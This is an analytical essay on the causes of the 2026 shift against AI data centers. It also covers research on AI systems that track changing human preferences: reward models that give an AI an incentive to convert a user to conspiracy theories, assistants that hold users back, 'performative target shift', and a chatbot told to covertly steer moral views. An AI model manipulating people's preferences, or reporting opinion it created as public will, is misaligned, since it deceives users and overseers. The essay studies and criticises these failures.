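POLITICO's January poll tested one possible cue, Trump's name, by asking about data centers in two ways. Among Harris voters, 49 percent supported a plan to build more of them across the country, but only 28 percent supported a push by Trump to develop AI by building them. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the 21-point drop can't be attributed to Trump alone. To explain a shift over time, his name would also have to come to mind more often than before. Some evidence suggests it did, since nearly half of Americans in October named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January.

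Many politicians seem to have followed the public. Change Research found that local support had fallen from 51 to 36 percent by December 2025, well before the midterm campaign peaked. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, later approved a one-year halt to new projects, and in August Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, endorsed a pause. Even Trump softened in October, urging developers to pay communities a "dividend". By then, 46 percent of Americans did not know where their House candidate stood, so they cannot have taken cues from that candidate.

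Trump's followers view AI development more favorably than data centers near their homes. Nearly 55 percent of supporters of his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. But 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 29 percent supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). People may be more likely to judge for themselves, rather than rely on a leader, when a project would be built nearby.

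### Open campaigns and hidden ones

Both sides have campaigned openly. POLITICO, using data from the tracking firm AdImpact, counted 579 ads that mentioned data centers in battleground races for the House, the Senate and governor. Nearly all of them portrayed data centers negatively, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them. Technology companies advertised the jobs and economic benefits that AI could bring, so those ads pushed against the shift.

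The ads may have spread opposition, but they probably did not start it. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion in projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Data Center Watch.

Open advertising can still deceive people. Claims about electric bills need the closest checking, because an ad that blames data centers could be accurate on the PJM grid and misleading elsewhere. Counting negative ads cannot reveal deception, so an investigator would have to compare each claim with local prices, then find out whether the sponsor of any false claim knew it was false.

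Messages in favor of data centers raise the same problem. The Rainey Center told voters about water recycling at data centers and asked whether it changed their view. The share who said it made them more supportive exceeded the share who said less supportive by 23 points among Republicans, 22 among independents and 17 among Democrats. This looks like parallel updating and suggests that favorable information could win back some support. But people who say a message changed their mind may only be being polite, and a message about water recycling leaves out the data centers that don't do it.

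Any claim of hidden influence would have to pass the same four-part test applied to the Russian posts of 2016. Without account records, payment records or internal documents, a charge that a company, advocacy group or foreign government covertly shifted opinion is only an allegation, even when the shift benefits the accused.

### How strong the case is for each cause

These verdicts apply to the rise in opposition to data centers in 2026.

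| Possible cause | Verdict | Evidence that would sharpen it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in measurement | Minor; rising awareness adds something to Pew's figures | August answers from only those people who had already heard of data centers in January |
| Generational turnover | Ruled out as a main cause | None needed for 2026; later surveys could show whether young adults keep their views |
| New information | Probably the largest cause, though some of it may have been wrong | Changes in opinion near new projects and in places where bills rose |
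| Elite cues | Probably a smaller cause, mostly among Democrats | Panels that record party and opinion before leaders take a position |
| Manipulation | Open | Fact-checks of ads, account records and proof of who paid |

The explanations rank differently for AI in general. The jump in 2023 came too fast for turnover to explain and fits a reaction to a new technology. Party cues are the leading explanation for why Democrats and Republicans have since changed places.

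Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so many of the same people may have answered in both January and August. Annenberg reports that people's earlier use of AI did not predict their later opposition to data centers, which suggests that it too can link people's answers over time. Researchers could use such records to check whether new opponents had previously supported data centers, been undecided or never heard of them, and whether Democrats changed their views before or after their leaders did.

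Pew also recruits its panel by home address, so researchers could compare the change in opinion near newly announced projects with the change elsewhere, much as the Danish study compared voters whose parties had and had not switched. They could also compare people on and off the PJM grid, since data centers seem to affect prices differently in the two areas. If opinion changed just as much where data centers had not raised bills, what people had heard about bills probably mattered more than the bills themselves.

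## AI systems that follow changing preferences: what models and experiments show

An AI system advising an American city council could handle changes in public opinion badly in two opposite ways. One is value lock-in: if the system had learned the public's views on data centers in March 2025, before the recent shift against them, and never asked again, it would still be telling the council that only a quarter of voters opposed building them locally. If it instead always adopted the views in its latest input, it would have followed the data center polls correctly, but also the bots in Britain's 2023 vaping consultation.

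Researchers have studied the failure to update on new preferences much more closely than the failure to tell real changes from false ones. Their models also show that an AI system can cause the preference changes it follows.

### When changing people pays

Developers usually train an AI system as if a person's preferences were fixed. They represent those preferences with a reward function, which scores each of the system's actions, and train the system to earn the highest total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the scores can change, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score she gives an action depends on θ, and the AI's actions can change θ.

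In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his ordinary state, Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing the theories turns him into a believer, who scores them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI's reward is the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each action. Over three rounds, it earns 30 by leaving him alone and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him conspiracy theories every time. Over ten rounds, the totals are 100 and 800. The AI has an incentive to change Bob's preferences, though nobody told it to, because he gives higher scores as a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have much the same incentive.

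An AI that judged everything by Bob's original preferences would have no reason to convert him. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would draw him back if he lost interest. *AI Finds A Way* suggests asking the public again from time to time. Doing this with Bob might not change what the AI shows him, because a believer would ask for more conspiracy theories.

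Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any persuasion that works |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
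| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
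| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must be no worse off than without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each objective it compares either leads the AI to influence people in ways they may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Its examples are small and invented. It also assumes that the AI knows exactly what a person would want in every state. This assumption strengthens the result, because even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not settle which ones should count.

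The natural shifts objective comes closest to accounting for why someone changed, but it separates only the AI's own influence from other causes. If a foreign campaign or a false news report would have turned Bob into a believer even without the AI, the change counts as natural.

Another of their examples shows why the cause of a preference change matters. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudges at first, but exercise energizes her, and then she wants them. Many people would approve of these nudges and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. But Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so a formula based only on preferences and how they change cannot distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could easily describe the combined preferences of a whole society, in which case the same problem would arise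 there.

### Changed minds or careless answers

A system that follows people's preferences also has to tell a change of mind from a slip. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently people answer a serious moral question. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney and chose which one should get the only kidney available. They knew eight facts about each patient, such as how many years of life a transplant would add, how many children depended on the patient and how much the patient used to drink.

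Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people would not recognize the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed every attention check.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other.

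Keswani and colleagues used two measures to separate noise from changed reasoning. Response stability is how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated pair. To measure model stability, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then checked how often each person's models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs, allowing for chance. Someone who weighs the facts the same way every time but wavers on close calls will have unstable responses but a stable model.

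The researchers split people at the median on each measure. 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, 55 had unstable responses but a stable model, and 49 had an unstable model but stable responses. A median split labels about half the people unstable on each measure, so the counts don't measure how common instability is in general.

Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, though it did worse than the network for every group. The network's predictions for the people unstable on both measures also tended to get worse as time passed after training. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual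 answer to a question only 80 percent of the time, a system given only the question cannot be right more than 80 percent of the time.

Keswani and colleagues measured changes in participants' reasoning but could not explain them. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. An AI should give more weight to their earlier answers if they were tired, but to their later ones if they had worked out what mattered most to them. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell which happened from choices alone, and that people would have to give their reasons.

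Random slips matter less to a system that serves a whole public, because they mostly cancel out. If 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of switching sides between two polls, and switches in both directions are equally likely, the result will typically move by about 1 percentage point. Slips do not cancel out when they have a common cause, such as a long questionnaire that leads tired people to pick the first option. The kidney study was also short and asked ordinary people about imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over years.

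### How far an assistant can hold its users back

Tomašev and colleagues, who adapted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models of social influence to AI assistants, studied what happens when a system updates too slowly. In their simulations everyone has a personal assistant. V is the user's position on some value, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the position that would serve the user best in current conditions, which they call the environment. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, the three change at each step as follows:

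new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new E = E + v

Here w is how quickly the user learns from experience, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, v is how far the environment moves, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user toward its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", on the theory that people trust an assistant that reflects their values and let it influence them.

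Eventually all three move at the same speed, v. For the assistant to keep pace, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails the user by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. For the user to move forward by v despite this, w(E − V) must equal v + αv/λ. Dividing by w gives

user's lag behind the environment = (α + λ)v / (λw).

The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and the environment moves by 0.002 per step. The user then lags the environment by 0.08, or 40 steps. If the assistant had no influence on her, she would be 20 steps behind. With an assistant that updates ten times more slowly, she would be 220 steps behind.

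She would be unlikely to blame the assistant. People in the model decide whether to use an assistant by how closely it matches their own values, not by how well either of them fits the world. With the default settings, the assistant is 0.02 away from the user, and she has a 99.8 percent chance of using it. With the slower assistant, the chance is still 82 percent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and note that a flattering assistant could hide the mismatch further.

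They also moved the environment suddenly, by 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Users recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they were still far from the new environment when the simulation ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in the basic model, so lock-in here means a long delay. With the other settings at their defaults, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 90 steps when α is 0.5, every 30 when it is 0.1, and every 14 without the assistant's influence. A society could still lag indefinitely if new shocks kept arriving before it recovered from earlier ones.

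Lock-in is worse when the environment depends on people, as laws and institutions do. Suppose institutions follow the public as fast as people learn from experience. Outside forces, such as new technology, would move society at half their own speed if assistants had no influence, at a third with the default assistants, and at a seventh if α were 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back their institutions, which give people less reason to change.

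One remedy is for the assistant to exert less influence and update faster whenever the user falls behind the environment. This works in simulation, where the assistant knows the environment exactly, but a real system would have to rely on indirect signs of it.

### Whether the environment defines the best values

In this model, whoever is closest to E is best off, so resisting a change always counts as a failure to adapt. In East Germany in 1985, loyalty to the government was among the views that made life easiest, and the model would have scored a dissident as badly adapted. The formula gives the same lag whether a change is useful or harmful. Tomašev and colleagues concede that they do not distinguish the two, and that when a change is harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, attachment to older values might protect people.

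Faster updating also reduces the lag in every case. If the assistant adopted the user's latest position at every step (λ = 1), she would be only 22 steps behind. That looks ideal because the model assumes the assistant always reads its user's values correctly. Real answers contain errors like those Keswani and colleagues measured. If those errors are random and independent, slower updating filters out more of the noise. With λ = 0.1, the typical error in the assistant's estimate is about 23 percent of the typical error in the answers, while with λ = 1 the two are equal.

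### A jury with changing members

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a three-stage method for keeping an AI system up to date with a whole population without retraining it from scratch.

1. The system learns from many people's choices between pairs of answers. It finds a small set of shared scoring functions and describes each person by how much weight they give to each function.
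2. When someone asks a question, a language model drafts several answers. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new people answer a small number of questions. The system works out their weights, keeps the shared functions as they were, and adds the new people to the pool of jurors.

For example, an answer might score 1 for care and 2 for respect for authority. A juror who weights care at 1.2 and authority at −0.4 rates it 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, while a juror who weights care at 0.5 and authority at 1.2 rates it 2.9. If another answer scores 2 for care and −1 for authority, the first juror rates it 2.8 and the second rates it −0.2, so the jurors rank the two answers in opposite orders.

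Freedman suggests choosing jurors with a sliding window, which means recruiting N new people in each period and dropping anyone who joined ω or more periods ago. If the public's values move by at most δ per period, then

distance between jury and public ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

The distance is how far jurors' values would have to move, on average, for the jury to match the public. Estimation error comes from misjudging jurors' weights, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is staleness, the error from jurors' values being out of date. The newest jurors are up to date and the oldest joined ω − 1 periods ago, so on average they are (ω − 1)/2 periods out of date. If δ is 0.01 a month, staleness adds at most 0.055 with a 12-month window and 0.175 with a 36-month window, on a scale where people with opposite values are 2 apart.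 But the longer window also triples the size of the jury, which reduces sampling error.

The guarantee accounts for people's values only as far as the original scoring functions can express them. If the public began to care about something those functions did not capture, the jury could badly misrepresent people's values and still satisfy the formula.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and set their weights on six moral concerns by hand. For example, three-quarters of the 16th-century group gave high weight to authority and purity, and 70 percent of the 21st-century group gave both a negative weight. The system inferred each person's weights from their choices, then ordered pairs of new answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries from different centuries mostly chose different answers to questions about gender equality, marriage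 and witchcraft.

Freedman built the differences between centuries into the weights, so they are not findings about history. The six concerns come from a questionnaire that other researchers had tested in 25 present-day populations but not in past ones. The simulated people also made choices using the same kind of formula that the system was fitting, which makes them easier to predict than the people in the kidney study. Freedman plans to use old polls and survey archives next.

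The choice of voting rule mattered more when the jury mixed centuries. Four rules chose the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jurors came from different centuries. A sliding window also mixes older and newer jurors, so after a large shift in opinion the voting rule could decide the outcome.

### The missing input: why opinion changed

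None of these systems takes the cause of a population's shift as an input. Freedman calls her model "intentionally agnostic" about whether values change because people come and go or because individuals change their minds. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a fixed population, so generational turnover cannot occur. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes other systems that adapt over time, such as ProgressGym, which is used to study how moral views from past centuries could guide future decisions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the field still lacks an account of how people's values should evolve as they interact with AI.

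The omission causes errors even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a jury's longest-serving members joined ten years ago. If opinion has shifted through cohort replacement, their old records still describe their generation accurately, and the system only needs to add young people and reweight by age. If people have changed their minds, the records are out of date. A sliding window discards the records in both cases, even though they are still accurate in the first.

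Combining opinions from different years creates a different error when the shift is thermostatic, meaning that people tend to want less of something when they think it has increased and more when they think it has fallen. In June 2024, 55 percent of Americans wanted less immigration. A year later, 30 percent did, probably in large part because people thought immigration had fallen. A jury drawn equally from both years would put the figure at 42.5 percent, which mixes answers about two different situations.

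### When fake people join the jury

Freedman's guarantee assumes that each new juror is a random member of the public. Suppose 54 percent of the public supports a plan, and the jury consists of ten people from each of the last ten months. One month, an operator fills all ten new places with fake people who oppose the plan. The 90 real jurors include about 49 supporters, so the jury now opposes the plan by 51 to 49. It will continue to oppose the plan until the fake jurors leave the jury, ten months after they joined.

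With a 50-month window, the same ten fakes would be part of a jury of 500, so support would fall only to 53 percent. But if real support fell overnight from 54 to 46 percent, this jury would take 26 months to show a majority against the plan, compared with six months for the jury with the shorter window. No window length solves both problems, because the system treats real and fake changes alike.

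Adjusting the window automatically could make fraud easier. Freedman notes that it is possible to calculate the best window from how fast values are changing, and faster change calls for a shorter window. If the system estimated that speed from its jurors' answers, a burst of fakes would look like a rapid change in opinion. Cutting the window from ten months to five would then double the fakes' share of the jury to 20 percent and lower measured support to 43 percent.

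In the update rule of Tomašev and colleagues, fake input can change what real people want. Suppose that fabricated posts distort an assistant's reading of its user, so that it always sees V + b instead of V. To keep things simple, let the environment stand still. The assistant's estimate settles at V + b, and it pulls the user by αb at every step. She stops moving when her own learning cancels that pull, which happens when

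V = E + αb/w.

With the default settings, α/w is 2, so a false reading of 0.1 moves her real values by 0.2. The result does not depend on the updating speed λ, so although slow updating filters out random errors, it would only delay the effect of a constant one. If the same thing happened to a whole population, the fabricated input would become a preference people really held. An honest survey would then find that preference, and screening the survey for bots would find nothing wrong.

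The size of this effect depends on α, which nobody has measured for a population. If the assistant's influence is much weaker than people's own learning, the shift in real values is smaller than the false reading that caused it. The eight-week experiment in which a slanted assistant argued about basic income suggests that occasional remarks have little influence.

### The AI's own influence as a feedback loop

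A system that both influences people and follows their preferences can end up following preferences it has shaped. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions change the values by which people will later judge it. This can happen without an obvious attempt to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach while following instructions to push people's moral ratings in a set direction.

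Suppose 54 percent of the public supports a plan, and a jury picks answers that favor the majority side. Suppose also that reading those answers increases the majority's margin above 50 percent by a twentieth each month. Support rises by only 0.2 points in the first month, too little for a poll to detect. If the effects last and accumulate, support reaches 57 percent after a year and 63 percent after two. Most persuasive effects fade, so the growth might be slower or stop.

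The jury would match the public closely throughout, so anyone who checked it against a good survey would conclude that it was working well. Tracking error measures the distance between the system and the public, and the system can reduce that distance by influencing public opinion.

The loop is stronger when people also learn about the world through the system. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to assistants that filter the news. If half of what the user learns about her environment reflects the assistant's estimate of her values, her lag grows from 40 steps to 90. If all of it does, she stops learning from the environment. Assistants can also learn from one another's output. If they learn faster from each other than from people, their estimates converge, and each estimate stays some distance from its own user's values, even if the users have never met.

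To find out how much of a shift the system caused, researchers would need to know how opinion would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use this baseline in their natural shifts objective. Researchers could withhold the system from a random group and compare that group's opinions with those of people who use it. But people in the group would still talk to friends who used the system, so the comparison would probably understate its influence. Once everyone relied on the system, it would also be hard to find a group it had not already affected.

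## What a public-serving AI should do about each cause

Suppose a city council uses an AI adviser, and support for charging drivers to enter the city center has risen from 40 to 52 percent. The adviser has to report what residents say and recommend what the council should do. The cause of the shift should affect the recommendation far more than the report. The council should always see that 52 percent of respondents favored the charge, along with the adviser's explanation of the shift, because nobody can check a figure that the adviser has corrected without saying so.

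Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are information about people's values and reasons, and that satisfying them should not be an AI's final goal. On this view, the right response to a new poll result depends on what it is evidence of.

### When nobody has changed their mind

If the rise came from a change in who answered the poll, the adviser should correct its estimate and keep its recommendation. An adviser could explain away almost any unwelcome poll this way, so it should choose its corrections before it sees the results and drop the explanation if a poll that uses a different method shows the same rise.

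When a poll changes because people have become more candid, the adviser should correct its estimate at once. If 52 percent wanted the charge all along but some were afraid to say so, the old estimate was wrong, and adjusting it slowly would prolong the error. But the social pressure may have reversed instead of easing, so that opponents now keep quiet. The adviser should therefore collect anonymous answers before it trusts the new figure.

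Thermostatic responses also leave people's goals unchanged. The share of Americans who want less immigration fell recently, and an adviser that took this to mean people wanted a higher level than before would probably have misread many of them. It should ask how much of something people want, as well as whether they want more or less.

Fabricated comments express nobody's preference, so the adviser should leave them out of any count. It should still read them, because a fake comment may contain a correct legal objection. The adviser will mistakenly exclude some comments from real people, especially those who sign form letters or ask a chatbot to put their opinion into words. Anyone whose comment it excludes should be able to restore it by confirming they sent it.

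### New information: the same goals by other means

Suppose a resident values a fall in childhood asthma at 10 on her own scale, and the charge would cost her 4 on the same scale. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the charge will reduce asthma, its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, and she opposes it. A true report then raises her estimate to 70 percent. The expected value becomes 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3, and she supports the charge, though the values she places on reducing asthma and on the cost have not changed.

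The adviser should now recommend the charge more strongly, but it should not conclude that residents have come to care more about health or less about driving. If a later study lowers her estimate to 30 percent, she will go back to opposing the charge, and an adviser that had recorded a new enthusiasm for road charges would wrongly expect her to keep supporting it.

To find out whether people's goals have changed, the adviser can ask supporters what they would want if the asthma finding turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider such questions a real improvement on taking people's reactions at face value, but only a partial one, because existing beliefs can influence these answers too.

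Facts can also change what people value for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people learn from experience what they find pleasant or unpleasant, and may revise their goals as a result. After Fukushima, more Germans described themselves as very averse to risk, which suggests a change broader than their opinion of reactors. The adviser should therefore treat "same goals, new means" as a starting assumption, and give it up if people's answers to more general questions change too.

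Another mistake would be to treat a predicted change in public opinion as if it had already happened. Some proposed AI systems aim to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Such an adviser might read the asthma report before residents do and tell the council to introduce the charge because residents would support it once they knew. That would replace the public's judgment with a forecast of it. The adviser should publicize the finding and let residents respond. If the matter is urgent, the council can act on its own authority, without claiming support it does not yet have.

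### Generational change: a little every year

If 1.5 percent of adults die each year and young people replace them, and 70 percent of the newcomers support the charge compared with 30 percent of those who died, support rises by 0.6 percentage points a year. The adviser should raise its estimate by that much each year and can keep using older residents' past answers.

Estimated support rises gradually from 40 percent, but the majority view changes only when support passes one half, in the seventeenth year. If the council is about to sign a 30-year contract that rules out a charge, the adviser should warn that a majority will probably want one for the contract's last 13 years.

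One objection is that such forecasts let people who cannot vote yet override current voters. The forecasts may also be wrong, since today's young adults could turn against the charge once they have children and cars. The adviser should report the forecast but give every living adult's opinion equal weight, regardless of age. Current voters may already be taking later generations into account. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that people vote for public projects that will barely begin to bring benefits before they die.

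### Opinion that follows a leader

The political scientist Lisa Disch argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that the temptation to give less weight to a view someone took from a party comes from a mistaken ideal. Researchers expect a democratic government to respond to what citizens already want, and then find that what citizens want depends heavily on context. Disch attributes the problem to that expectation rather than to the citizens.

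In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch gives the example of leaded gasoline. Few Americans in the 1970s worried about it on their own. Others raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. Disch describes a "constituency paradox" in which people want representatives to obey their wishes, but also to show them things worth wanting that they had not thought of.

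If this is right, the Danish voters who followed their party in supporting shorter unemployment benefits have the same claim to be counted as anyone else. An adviser may still recommend waiting, because a leader who has changed position once may do it again. The council can follow the new majority immediately when a decision is easy to undo, such as a one-month trial of the driving charge. Selling a road to a private operator is harder to undo, so the council should first wait for a second poll some months later, or for an election. The Danish shift would have shown up in a second poll, since most of it remained about a year and a half after the party changed its position.

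However, waiting favors whatever policy is already in place. If the adviser recommended waiting only for cue-led opinion, it would also give less weight to people who rely on parties because they have no time to study policy themselves. The length of the wait should depend on how hard the decision is to undo, and the same rule should apply to any sudden shift, including one that follows the news. A referendum or a council vote should end the wait, because voters and elected bodies have an authority that the adviser lacks.

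### Minds that a deception has changed

Disch tolerates much leadership that others would call manipulation, but not pretense. The example in the Democracy Paradox interview is the journalist Mark Danner's account of the Iraq war, in which American and British leaders agreed to fight and then staged an investigation and an ultimatum for the public. Disch objects that this is "pretending to do something that you are not doing."

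Suppose the adviser has proof that a toll-camera company invented the asthma finding and that the lie caused the whole 12-point rise. The adviser could ignore the new support, try to talk residents out of it, or expose the lie and ask them again.

The case for disregarding an opinion produced by deception draws on Goodin's idea of laundering preferences, which means refusing to count some of them in a public decision. Goodin looks for reasons to do this in the person's own preferences. Someone who refuses to wear a seat belt, for instance, may have plans that depend on surviving a crash. Franklin and colleagues supply a reason that fits deception, which is that people have preferences about how they come to want things as well as about what they want. If a resident would hate to hold an opinion because a camera company lied to her, her own preferences give the council a reason to ignore that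 opinion.

But the adviser would need to know whose opinions the lie had produced. Of the 52 percent of residents who now support the charge, 40 percent supported it before, and the adviser usually can't tell these earlier supporters from the 12 percent who joined them. Some of the new supporters may since have found better reasons. Goodin also assumes that people will eventually be grateful to officials who were right to overrule them, and relies on elections to remove officials who were wrong. Residents can't vote an AI system out of office, and a persuasive system could talk them into being grateful even if it was wrong.

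If the adviser argued residents out of their new view, it would be campaigning, and would then report the result of its own campaign as public opinion. Kazeev and Phan want every AI system to respect accuracy, honesty and the law whatever its users prefer. They treat honesty as a fixed limit because a system that could weigh it against good results would learn to deceive people for their own good. Their rule would stop the adviser from fighting the company's lie with another lie, but it would still allow framing and emphasis, which an adviser could use to steer people a long way.

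The better response is to publish the evidence about the company, correct the finding, and ask residents again once they have had time to argue about it. Nora Ammann's work, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, offers a reason. Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about, regardless of whether the new values are good. One person may come to love jazz by choosing to listen to it for weeks, and another because she joined a cult that used drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They differ in how far they directed the change and could have stopped it. Disclosure gives residents a chance to reverse a change they did not direct. The adviser needs no opinion on the charge itself, and it should accept the second answer even if support stays at 52 percent.

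*Constituency Deliberation* objects that nobody can tell legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation by looking at the evidence. This is a serious problem for an adviser that disregards opinions, because it has to decide whether people were educated or manipulated. Disclosure only requires the adviser to show that the company made up the finding and hid its role, and company records could establish both.

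Disclosure may not work. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that false claims can keep influencing people and that repetition makes them feel truer, so a correction that repeats the lie may reinforce it. Exposing the source may not help much either, since the chatbot in the college tuition experiment was just as persuasive when it admitted to being an AI. If support is still 52 percent after the disclosure, the council cannot be sure whether residents have reconsidered or are still influenced by the lie. It could therefore choose a version of the charge that is easy to cancel.

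If a false belief began as an honest mistake, the adviser should correct it and ask again in the same way, without accusing anyone.

### When the adviser itself moved opinion

An adviser that answers residents' questions about the charge will change some of their minds. Suppose the council gave a random half of residents access to it, and support reached 55 percent among them and 49 percent among the rest. Overall support would be 52 percent, but it would have been about 49 without the adviser, so the adviser would be reporting a majority that it had created.

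The adviser should publish both figures, hand over its records and take no further part in the decision. Somebody else should run the next survey. The council should not simply subtract the 3 points, because they reflect the views of real residents, some of whom may have learned something true. It also should not treat them as a mandate, especially not one for giving the adviser a bigger role.

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and proposes limits on how much a system may change a person over time. It separates the AI's own actions from the way designers set up the interaction. This helps to assign responsibility, because the order in which a screen lists two options can affect opinion regardless of what the model writes.

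One proposed limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that a person still approve of what happened when she looks back with her final views. A thorough manipulation could pass this test, because the person it converted would approve of it. Comparing residents who had access with those who did not is a better check because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

Banning all influence would also be a mistake. If the asthma report is true, an adviser that stays silent leaves residents worse informed. The adviser should answer their questions, give the evidence on both sides, and keep a record so that others can measure the adviser's influence.

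### A jump in the consultation but not in the panel

The adviser will rarely know the cause of a shift for certain. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that support for the charge jumps from 40 to 52 percent in the council's online consultation. The adviser initially gives new information a 45 percent chance of being the cause, an elite cue 35 percent and fabrication 20 percent. It then sees that support stayed at 40 percent in a panel of residents that a pollster recruited by random sampling.

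If residents had changed their minds for either of the first two reasons, the panel's answers would probably have shifted too, so the chance of a flat panel is 10 percent. If the comments are fake, the chance is 90 percent. Using Bayes' rule, the adviser multiplies each reason's starting probability by the chance of a flat panel under that reason, then divides by the sum of those products, 0.26.

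| Cause | Before the panel result | Chance of a flat panel | Product | After the panel result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| Elite cue | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Fabrication | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.69 |

Fabrication is now the most likely cause, but whether to exclude the new comments also depends on the cost of being wrong. If the council considers it three times as bad to exclude real comments as to count fake ones, it can set the costs at 3 and 1. Excluding the comments then has an expected cost of 0.31 × 3 = 0.93, and counting them has an expected cost of 0.69 × 1 = 0.69. The council should count them, even though they are probably fake. In general, exclusion is the better of the two only when

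probability of fabrication > cost of excluding real comments ÷ (cost of excluding real comments + cost of counting fakes),

which is 3/4 with these costs.

The threshold falls if the council is about to do something permanent based on the comments. If the harm from counting fakes is rated 10, the threshold drops to 3/13, or 0.23, and exclusion becomes much the better choice. Because these ratings are judgments about what matters, the council should set them before the consultation opens.

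Checking the comments first is often better than either option. Suppose a check adds a loss of 0.2 in delay and effort, catches 90 percent of fake batches and wrongly rejects 5 percent of real ones. If the losses from each mistake are the same as before, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.32, less than half the expected loss from counting the comments unchecked.

The calculation has a serious flaw because the list of causes leaves out an innocent explanation. Real supporters of the charge may have organized and written in, without any change in what the wider public thinks, and that would also produce a flat panel. Suppose the adviser starts with 35 percent for information, 25 percent for a cue, and 20 percent each for fabrication and organized supporters. If a flat panel is equally likely under fabrication and organized supporters, each ends at 43 percent. An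 adviser that had never considered organized supporters would have been 69 percent sure of fabrication on the same evidence.

Contacting a random sample of the people named can show whether they wrote the messages. If twenty confirm that they did and none deny it, widespread use of stolen names is very unlikely, provided the fakers cannot reply in their place. The adviser should then report that 52 percent of the people who wrote in and 40 percent of residents support the charge. The council can consider both figures, since the people who wrote in may care more or know more about the charge.

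### Who may call an opinion manipulated

The worst failure would be for an AI adviser to ignore the public whenever it can describe the public as misled. Governments have always been able to say their opponents are misled, and an AI system would let them attach a probability to that claim.

Even a fairly accurate adviser would often be wrong when it labels a shift as manipulated. Suppose deception is the main cause of 5 in every 100 shifts, and the adviser detects 4 of them but also mislabels 10 percent of the other 95. It will label 13 or 14 shifts as manipulated, about 70 percent of them wrongly.

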